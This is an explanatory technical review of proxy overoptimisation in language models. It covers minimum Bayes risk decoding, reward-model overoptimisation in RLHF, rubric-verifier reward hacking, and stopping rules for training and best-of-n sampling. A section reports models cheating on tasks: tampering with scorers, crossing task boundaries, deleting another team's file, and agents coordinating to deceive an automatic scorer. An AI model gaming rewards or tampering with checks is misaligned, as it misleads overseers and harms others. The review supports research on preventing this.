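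They recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from the early 2000s. The system draws S translations, y₁ to y_S, and compares each one with all of them using a similarity score u. It returns the one with the highest average:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{h \in \{y_1,\dots,y_S\}}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y_s, h)$$

Suppose the system draws three translations of a German sentence, and u is the share of the five words that two translations have in common.

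| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The meeting starts at noon | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| B: The meeting begins at noon | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| C: The meeting starts at nine | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The system chooses A. If a fourth draw were empty, it would match only itself and average 0.25, far below the others, even if it were more probable than any of them. The result also depends on the choice of u. Counting shared words gives B and C the same score, although "begins" is a harmless synonym and "nine" is a serious mistake. If u were 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the method would again be searching for the most probable translation.

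Eikema and Aziz tested the method with 30 draws per sentence. They used METEOR, which measures overlap with a human translation, both as u and to judge the results. The last column shows the score they would have got by using the human translation to pick the best of the 30 draws.

| Languages, both directions | Beam search | One random draw | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
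| English and German | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| English and Nepali or Sinhala | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

The results for minimum Bayes risk were promising but mixed. It did worse than beam search for German, and its advantage for Nepali and Sinhala came entirely from translating out of English. Beam search on models trained with label smoothing scored 25.9 for those languages, nearly matching minimum Bayes risk. Using METEOR both to choose translations and to score them also favoured minimum Bayes risk. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 30 sampled translations require 900 comparisons.

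### Whether large language models have the same problem

Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model released in 2023, to each of 1,000 instructions. The response was empty for 70.7% of them. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions that other developers had trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer, which fits the explanation based on the number of good answers.

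Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that pushing for higher probability can still lower the quality of newer models' output. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B became sharply less accurate once the beam was wider than 2, while the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B levelled off or declined. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) reports that widening the beam to 4 lowered a Llama model's score by 5.4 points and a Mistral model's by 3.9, although the same search helped when a separate reward model did the scoring. Because these tests used beam search or sampling, they do not show whether the most probable response is still empty.

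*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) helps explain such results. Across different questions in the same test, more probable answers were usually correct more often. But changing the search to produce more probable answers did not reliably raise accuracy, and probability was a poor guide to which of several answers to the same question was correct. Probability can therefore indicate which questions a model handles well without being a good objective for choosing an answer.

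Translation still benefits from some preference for probable outputs. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compared beam search, with a beam size of 5, to random sampling in translation systems built on language models. Beam search was slower but consistently gave better translations.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding since 2024

*Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top systems in recent editions of WMT, the main annual translation competition, generated many candidates and selected among them, either when translating or when preparing training data. Minimum Bayes risk decoding is one of the two main ways to select. Developers now usually score candidates with a neural metric such as COMET, which is trained to predict how people would rate a translation, instead of word overlap.

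The metric is also a proxy, and choosing translations by their metric scores can exploit its errors. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compares metric scores with human ratings and finds that the metric used for selection overstated the quality of the chosen translations, as did other neural metrics. People rated translations more highly when they were selected with several metrics together than with one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), from the organisers of that year's competition, warns that its automatic scores might favour systems that use metrics to select translations, and leaves the official ranking to human judges.

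The best number of candidates can also depend on the metric. In tests of a small speech-translation device, *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) found that two measures of surface overlap were highest with 10 candidates, while COMET was highest with 3. The COMET gain was only 0.002, so the result illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of its size.

The number of candidates worth drawing varies by sentence. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, drew 1,024 translations of each sentence. With one translation model, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while the rest were still improving. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted fairly well how much a sentence would gain, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.69, but predicted poorly how many candidates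 it would need. These gains may be overstated, because COMET was used both to select the translations and to score them.

Chen and colleagues therefore decide when to stop as the candidates are generated. Their program, QUIT, generates eight candidates at a time and records the best average similarity after each batch. In the version they highlight, it compares the best scores across eight batches and stops if they vary by no more than 0.001. Otherwise it continues, up to 512 candidates. For minimum Bayes risk decoding, this cut the average time per text segment from 55 seconds to 25, nearly all by generating fewer candidates. Quality stayed very close to that of the full search on every automatic metric they used.

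The user has to set the threshold (0.001) and the number of batches, but does not need a human translation. QUIT uses the output of the full search as the standard to match, so it can detect when more candidates have stopped changing the score but not when they have started to make the translation worse. In some tests where a separate quality model chose the translation, stopping early gave better scores on independent metrics than drawing all 512 candidates.

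## Training a language model against a learned reward

A translation system uses its proxy to choose among outputs without changing the model that writes them. Developers of chat assistants also use a proxy to train the model itself. Training can take a model much further from its original behaviour than choosing among samples usually does, so deciding when to stop matters more.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r(y) and r(y′), the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is

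$$P(y \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73%, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons. As training changes the language model, its answers look less like the ones in those comparisons, and the scores become less reliable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting and emojis among the features that language models exploit to raise their scores.

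### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse by the true objective. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stood in for the true objective. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score. They set the original language model's average gold score to 0, and one point is one standard deviation.

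One of their examples is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The proxy here had 12 million parameters.

| Answers sampled | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled paragraph about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

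The proxy scored the right answer highest among 10 samples, but scored a tornado highest among 100. The gold score then recovered, but the large model that assigns it is also an imperfect judge, since it rated the pothole above the sponge. The gold score on a single question can rise or fall like this, and the regular pattern appeared only in averages over many questions.

### The fitted curves and their turning points

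Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The average gold score G followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on both the optimisation method and the reward model. Roughly, a measures how much the optimisation gains at first, and b measures how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the start of training.

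The turning point is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad G(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so

$$d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad G(d^*) = b\,e^{a/b-1}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n (these are not fitted values). The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes roughly 1,400 samples. By d = 5, a divergence of 25, the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when d ≈ 4.5, a divergence of about 20.

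The formulas also show how much gain is lost by stopping too early or too late. The table gives the share of the peak gain achieved when training stops at different multiples of the best KL divergence. These shares are the same for every a and b.

| KL divergence, relative to the best | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
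| Four times | 0% | 61% |

The peak is fairly flat, so a developer does not need to locate it precisely. Stopping too early by some factor also does less harm than stopping too late by the same factor. If these curves hold, a developer who is unsure where the peak is should aim to stop a little before their best guess.

### What moved the turning point

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the value of a barely changed with the size of the reward model, while b fell steadily. In the example above, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the best KL divergence from about 20 to about 106 and the peak from 1.8 to 3.1, so a small error in estimating b could put a predicted stopping point far from the real one.

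More comparisons also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same comparisons brought none. The size of the language model mattered less than they had expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

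They also tested the effect of a KL penalty. At any given divergence from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. It only made the model settle closer to where it started, much as ending training earlier would have done. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the main practical difference between the two methods is that developers must choose the penalty before training, whereas they can save versions of the model during training and pick one afterwards.

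This work is now dated, since it used language models from the GPT-3 family. Around the same time, OpenAI reported that on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to fall. The experiment also left out errors in human judgement. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. They expected that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

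### Overoptimisation in current training

A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, finds overoptimisation "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes. ("Reward hacking" means gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the reward.) Recent experiments have found overoptimisation in the newer kinds of reward that developers use alongside reward models trained on human preferences.

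One of these is the rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A second language model, called the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong verifier. They compared each verifier's judgements with those of a panel of three leading models. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on 92% of both.

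Every 25 training steps, the three panel models judged the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met. Under the weak verifier, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so most of the apparent progress by the end was error. Under the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. A typical verifier mistake was to accept an answer that met only one of two requirements in a criterion.

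*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall when it tested models on questions unlike those in training. In its medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In the science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. The program replaces the learned reward, but its checks can still be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies checkers that only pass or fail an answer. An incorrect answer that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, and the paper derives conditions under which training favours the incorrect answer.

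Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. They weakened the checker in seven ways and trained against each version. With one lenient checker, the proxy reward ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, though the size of that fall is uncertain because the test had only 96 episodes. They also report that an audit of the checker and a short pilot run together predicted what kind of failure training would produce, which is more useful for deciding when to stop.

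### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often finished models cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One model had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

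| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the models near the top is uncertain. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise.

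The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found models cheating in its tests in July 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a run as cheating when the model goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. On cyber-security tasks, five OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

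Neither set of tests shows whether stopping training earlier would have reduced the cheating, because both examined only finished models. They do show that models can now attack the proxy itself, the possibility that Gao and colleagues left out. Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test exchanged messages looking for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. A curve fitted to earlier versions of a model may not predict a new trick like this.

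### Checking saved versions

The most direct stopping rule is to save the model at intervals, have people or a stronger model judge each version, and keep the best. This rule requires no theory of how the proxy fails, but it requires judgements that were not used in training, and enough of them to tell the versions apart. With 400 independent judgements, for example, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a one-point decline could not be reliably detected. If developers compare many versions using the same judgements, they also start to favour versions that scored well by chance, as in hyperparameter tuning.

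Strong judges are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the model being trained. They showed it the rubric, sampled ten answers to each question, and compared the probability of each answer with and without the rubric. The two probabilities become closer as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, this measure was closely correlated with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 training steps of it. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no useful signal to stop. Four runs are too few to show that the method works generally.

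Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose an automatic stopping rule for companies that train many customers' models on shared processors. A program tests each model at intervals, ends the run after k consecutive declines in the test score (k = 2 by default), and keeps the best saved version. They tried the rule on simulated workloads in which 80% of the jobs were RLHF runs. In 60% of those runs the test score peaked and then fell, and in the other 40% it kept improving.

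| Rule | Overoptimised runs stopped | Other runs stopped | Computing time spent after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 0% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% of its length | 100% | 64.5% | 19.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 32.4% |
| Stop after two consecutive declines | 99.3% | 1.5% | 26.9% |

The "other runs" seem to include jobs that did not use RLHF, because the second rule stops every RLHF run and would otherwise score 100% in that column. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

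The best k depends on how often the program tests the model. The default interval was 15% of the run, and the scores peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through. This left few tests after the peak, so with k = 4 the rule almost never ended a run. Testing every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% at the default interval and less than 1% when testing every 30%.

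Noise made the rule less reliable. It caught 89% of the overoptimised runs when the test scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, and 70% when the standard deviation was 0.12. Plateaus could cause more false stops than the simulation suggests, because its healthy runs never level off for long. If a score stays flat apart from independent noise, three successive test scores will decline one time in six. Over six tests, the rule would stop about half of such runs by chance, including any that would have improved later. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the rule on records of real training.

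### Setting a KL budget

A developer can instead set a limit on the KL divergence before training and stop when the model reaches it. This requires no judgements during training, but the developer has to know a suitable limit, usually from earlier runs with the same training method. If the reward has heavy-tailed errors, even a low KL divergence may not protect the true objective at all.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the limit should grow with the amount of preference data. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

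$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Both terms come from the formula for the best of many draws. The best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average, and picking it produces a KL divergence of about log n from the original model, which explains the K term. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, so we cannot use the data to identify anything better than the best of those. Once K exceeds the second term, moving further from the original model cannot raise the bound.

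By this formula, ten times as much data supports a KL budget larger by log 10, or about 2.3. The provably achievable gain grows more slowly, as if the same data added only 1.15 to the budget. If a budget of 9 suited the old data, a budget of 11.3 would raise the maximum gain by only 12%. Because p is hard to measure, the formula is better for adjusting a limit that already works than for setting a first one.

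Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, both for best-of-n and for a method that shifts the language model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers. This supports the shape of the relationship, although the test again used a reward model in place of people.

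### Capping, combining and refreshing rewards

Some methods change the reward so that training can continue. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) studies rewards that add up several components, such as relevance and politeness. The researchers estimate the score at which each component stops being a useful guide, and train the model not to go beyond that cap, so each component has its own stopping rule. The algorithm adjusts the components' weights during training, so a model that is already polite enough can still improve its relevance. Finding the caps requires some measure of the true objective, and they have to be found together because correlations between the components change where the caps should be.

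Another approach is to train several reward models and lower the reward when they disagree. Suppose three reward models give one answer 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1, and another answer 9.5, 9.3 and 4.0. The second answer has the higher average, 7.6 against 7.0, but a developer who uses the lowest score would give the first the higher reward. Huang and colleagues cite several research groups that penalise answers whose reward is uncertain in this way. Extra reward models take more computing time, but they require no new human judgements during training.

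The method detects only errors that the reward models do not share. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Agreement between them would therefore be weaker evidence of quality than agreement between verifiers with unrelated flaws.

Developers can also refresh the reward model by collecting judgements of the language model's latest answers and retraining on them. Gao and colleagues work out what their reinforcement-learning curve would predict if developers did this at regular intervals. If training covers the total distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model as good as the first, the gold score becomes

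$$G(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, using two stages instead of one raises the gold score at d = 4.5 from about 1.8 to 3.0. With k stages, the formula puts the turning point k times as far away and makes the peak k times as high. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, and they expect the formula to fail once the stages become very short.

Retraining a whole reward model at every step takes too much computing time, so Huang and colleagues update only a small part of it, using information from inside the language model. This raised the language model's win rate on a standard test of chat responses by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. The method needs no new human labels because the reward model learns from the answers it scores highest and lowest. It can help the reward model keep up with changes in the language model, but it has no obvious way to correct a mistake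 the reward model makes consistently.

### Stopping earlier or repairing the reward

Research published since 2025 mostly treats repairing the reward as the main remedy and stopping as a precaution. The leading developers have said little publicly about which they rely on more. Aouad and colleagues describe a limit on KL divergence as the consensus recipe, and Zhang and colleagues present EvalStop as a safety net for when repairs are incomplete. A developer who repairs the reward still has to decide when to end each run.

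Mahmoud and colleagues tested the versions saved during their medical runs on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical answers. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of its run, when it scored 0.316. Stopping the first model at step 200 would have avoided its loss, but the strong verifier led to a higher score without early stopping. Because the strong verifier costs substantially more to run, stopping early is still worthwhile for a developer who cannot afford it.

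A better verifier did not fix the rubric's flaws. Strong judges rated the trained model above the original when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Stronger judges checking saved versions of the model would have missed this decline if they had used the same rubric.

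## Choosing how many answers to sample from a language model

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a language model and returns the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the language model. A larger n applies more optimisation pressure, so deciding when to stop means choosing n. A bad choice is easy to correct because the next question can use a different n.

Gao and colleagues fitted the true reward under best-of-n sampling with a curve that rises to one peak and then falls. If the true reward always followed such a curve, a developer could increase n until the true reward first dropped, and no larger n would do better.

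### The average true reward at each n

The outcome of best-of-n depends only on how the answers rank. We can therefore replace each score by its percentile u, the fraction of the model's answers to that question that score lower. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u, the average true reward of best-of-n is

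$$V(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

Suppose that r(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰. For most answers the second term hardly matters (at the 80th percentile it subtracts less than 0.01), but for the very highest scores it subtracts 0.5. The true reward therefore rises with the score up to about the 89th percentile and then falls. The integral gives

$$V(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{0.5\,n}{n+20}.$$

| Answers sampled | Average percentile of the winner | Average true reward |
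|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.476 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.717 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.746 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.719 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.573 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.509 |

The best choice is n = 8, but any n from 4 to 16 comes within 0.03 of the peak. By n = 100, most of the improvement over a single random answer is gone, although the proxy score is still rising.

### When there is only one turning point

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that V(n), the average true reward, can take only four shapes as n grows: it always rises, always falls, rises to a single peak and then falls, or falls to a single low point and then rises. Their theorem requires that the true reward is bounded and that increasing n shifts probability steadily towards higher percentiles, which is true of best-of-n.

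| Shape | Example of r(u) | V(1) | V(8) | V(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | u | 0.500 | 0.889 | 0.990 |
| Rise, then fall | u − 0.5u²⁰ | 0.476 | 0.746 | 0.573 |
| Fall, then rise | 1 − u + u²⁰ | 0.548 | 0.397 | 0.843 |
| Steady decline | 1 − u | 0.500 | 0.111 | 0.010 |

The theorem is too broad as stated. If r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which is bounded and never negative, V(n) peaks at 0.553 when n = 4, falls to 0.447 when n = 26, and then climbs towards 1. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss much better results. The proof wrongly applies a classical result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

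Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) cannot have more turning points than r(u), the curve of true reward against proxy percentile. If r(u) has a single peak, then V(n) has at most one peak, and it is optimal to stop at the first n where another answer brings no gain. In the counterexample, r(u) has two turning points, so V(n) can also have two.

Their proof also shows which answers matter at each n. After n answers, another one changes the result only if it scores higher than the best so far, and such changes mostly involve percentiles near n/(n + 1). The gain from another answer therefore depends mainly on whether the true reward is rising or falling there. At n = 8 this is the 89th percentile, where the true reward peaks in the example.

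Khalaf and colleagues suggest predicting the shape of V(n) from the slope of r(u) at the lowest and highest percentiles. If r(u) rises at the bottom and falls at the top, they predict that V(n) will rise and then fall. But the slope at the bottom is a poor guide, because the higher-scoring of two answers comes from the upper half three times out of four. For example, if the true reward rises only up to the 20th percentile and then falls steadily back to its starting level, best-of-2 is already worse on average than a single random answer.

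### Finding the turning point with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, estimates the best n from a calibration sample:

1. Sample answers from the language model and give each one a proxy score and a true score. The true scores might come from a stronger reward model that is too expensive to use on every question.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. Find the n at which the slope of V(n) is zero, treating n as a continuous number.
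4. Round to the nearest whole number.

Differentiating V(n) gives the equation for step 3:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor 1 + n log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so raising n slightly shifts weight from answers below that percentile to answers above it. In the example, the equation gives n ≈ 7.8, which rounds to 8. At n = 8, that percentile is the 88th.

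The slope of V(n) is also zero at a minimum, so a developer should check that V(n) peaks at the solution. For r(u) = 1 − u + u²⁰, the equation gives n ≈ 4.5, and 4 and 5 are the worst possible choices. It may be simpler to calculate V(n) directly for every n up to the size of the calibration sample, which needs no further data. Direct calculation also shows how flat the peak is. In the earlier example, the eighth answer adds less than 0.001, so with noisy data the estimated gain could turn negative well before or after the true peak.

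The calibration applies only to the language model, the reward model and the kind of question that the developer sampled. Gui and colleagues found that it can also depend on how the reward model receives its input. They used a reward model, Tulu, to score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When Tulu received both the problem and the answer, the share of winning answers that were correct showed no clear decline. When it received only the answer, the share peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. Hiding the problem but keeping the usual chat format produced no clear decline, so the change of format in the answer-only test probably contributed to the drop.

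### Soft best-of-n

With soft best-of-n, the developer draws n answers but does not always keep the top scorer. The computer picks answer i at random with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda s_j}},$$

where s_i is its proxy score. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Suppose that three answers have percentiles of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.99, used as their scores. With λ = 5, the computer picks them with probabilities of 6%, 26% and 68%. With λ = 20, it picks the last one 98% of the time.

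Soft best-of-n is most useful when n is already too high. In the example with r(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰, ordinary best-of-n falls towards 0.5 as n grows, but soft best-of-n with λ at about 9 still gives about 0.74. Keeping the best of eight answers gives slightly more and requires far less computation, so a developer who can choose n has little reason to soften the choice here.

HedgeTune can also estimate λ for a given n. This is harder than estimating n, because the single-extremum theorem does not cover soft best-of-n, and Khalaf and colleagues report that simple estimates can be numerically unstable. They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, samples that many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It comes very close to the highest average proxy score possible at a given KL divergence. Because best-of-Poisson still selects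 by proxy score, it also has a turning point, and its average number of answers needs the same calibration.

### Tests on synthetic and trained reward models

Khalaf and colleagues first built a proxy with a known flaw. They had a language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and a reward model score them. They then reversed the top scores, so that among the highest 5% to 20% of summaries, a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. They measured how often the chosen summary's true reward was at least 10% higher than a random summary's. Under ordinary best-of-n, this share rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, and HedgeTune found the peak. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples. The test confirms that the method works when the flaw has the expected shape, but it used only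 one prompt.

For a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores served as the true reward. The small models had 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, either with a quarter of the labels wrong or without these errors. Each of the 800 prompts had 12,600 answers. As n increased, the true reward often rose and then fell, more clearly when the small model had learned from fewer comparisons or from noisy labels. In those cases, soft best-of-n reached about the same peak as ordinary best-of-n and then stayed almost level.

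With some of the small models, sampling more answers made results worse from the start, so the best policy was to return a random answer. With others, results got worse and then improved as n rose, a pattern that Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking" and do not explain. A developer who tested only small values of n on such a model would wrongly conclude that sampling more answers was harmful.

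Larger reward models usually do better, but size doesn't guarantee good choices. In the public data that Gui and colleagues analysed, clear declines were rare and occurred in code generation. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three other models, including the much larger Nemotron-340B, made the choice of program worse from the second answer onwards, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by n = 32.

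Gui and colleagues also tested a rule for capping n. They used half of the prompts to check whether the top eighth of answers by score was correct less often than the average answer. If so, they used that half to choose a cap; otherwise, they kept n at 32. On the other half, the rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points across all 65 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.68 for a version of soft best-of-n, a difference that could be due to chance. On the six combinations where the top eighth was correct less often than average, both methods raised accuracy by about 9 points. The cap is the better choice for most developers because it works about as well and requires fewer answers.

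### Comparing the scores of right and wrong answers

True scores are often unavailable, and using one calibrated n for every question ignores the differences between questions. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Taro Yano, Yoichi Ishibashi and Masafumi Oyamada propose a rule that uses only the proxy scores for the question at hand. They consider questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong one.

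Suppose the scores of right answers and wrong answers are each normally distributed, with a different mean μ and standard deviation σ for each group. With few answers, the highest-scoring one tends to come from the group with the higher mean. The maximum of n normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so with many answers the highest-scoring one comes from the group with the larger standard deviation. If right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger standard deviation, accuracy rises and later falls as more answers are sampled. This can happen without heavy-tailed scores because the spread of the scores depends on whether the answer is right.

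Let Δμ be the difference between the two means and Δσ the difference between the two standard deviations. Setting the two approximate maxima equal gives the crossover:

$$n^* = e^{\frac{1}{2}(\Delta\mu/\Delta\sigma)^2}.$$

If the means are 1 apart, n\* is about 23 when the standard deviations differ by 0.4 and about 268,000 when they differ by 0.2.

Yano and colleagues acknowledge that the crossover, n\*, is not the best number of answers to sample. Suppose half of all answers are right, and their scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while the scores of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. Calculated without the approximation, accuracy peaks at about 67% with seven or eight answers, then falls to about 64% at the crossover of 23 and about 57% at 100. Stopping at n\* would be late here, but it would prevent most of the loss.

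Without labels, nobody knows which scores belong to right answers. Yano and colleagues therefore fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and assume that the group with the higher mean is right. Sampling ends once three conditions hold:

- The language model has written at least 32 answers.
- The lower-scoring group has the larger standard deviation.
- The estimated n\* is no greater than the number of answers so far.

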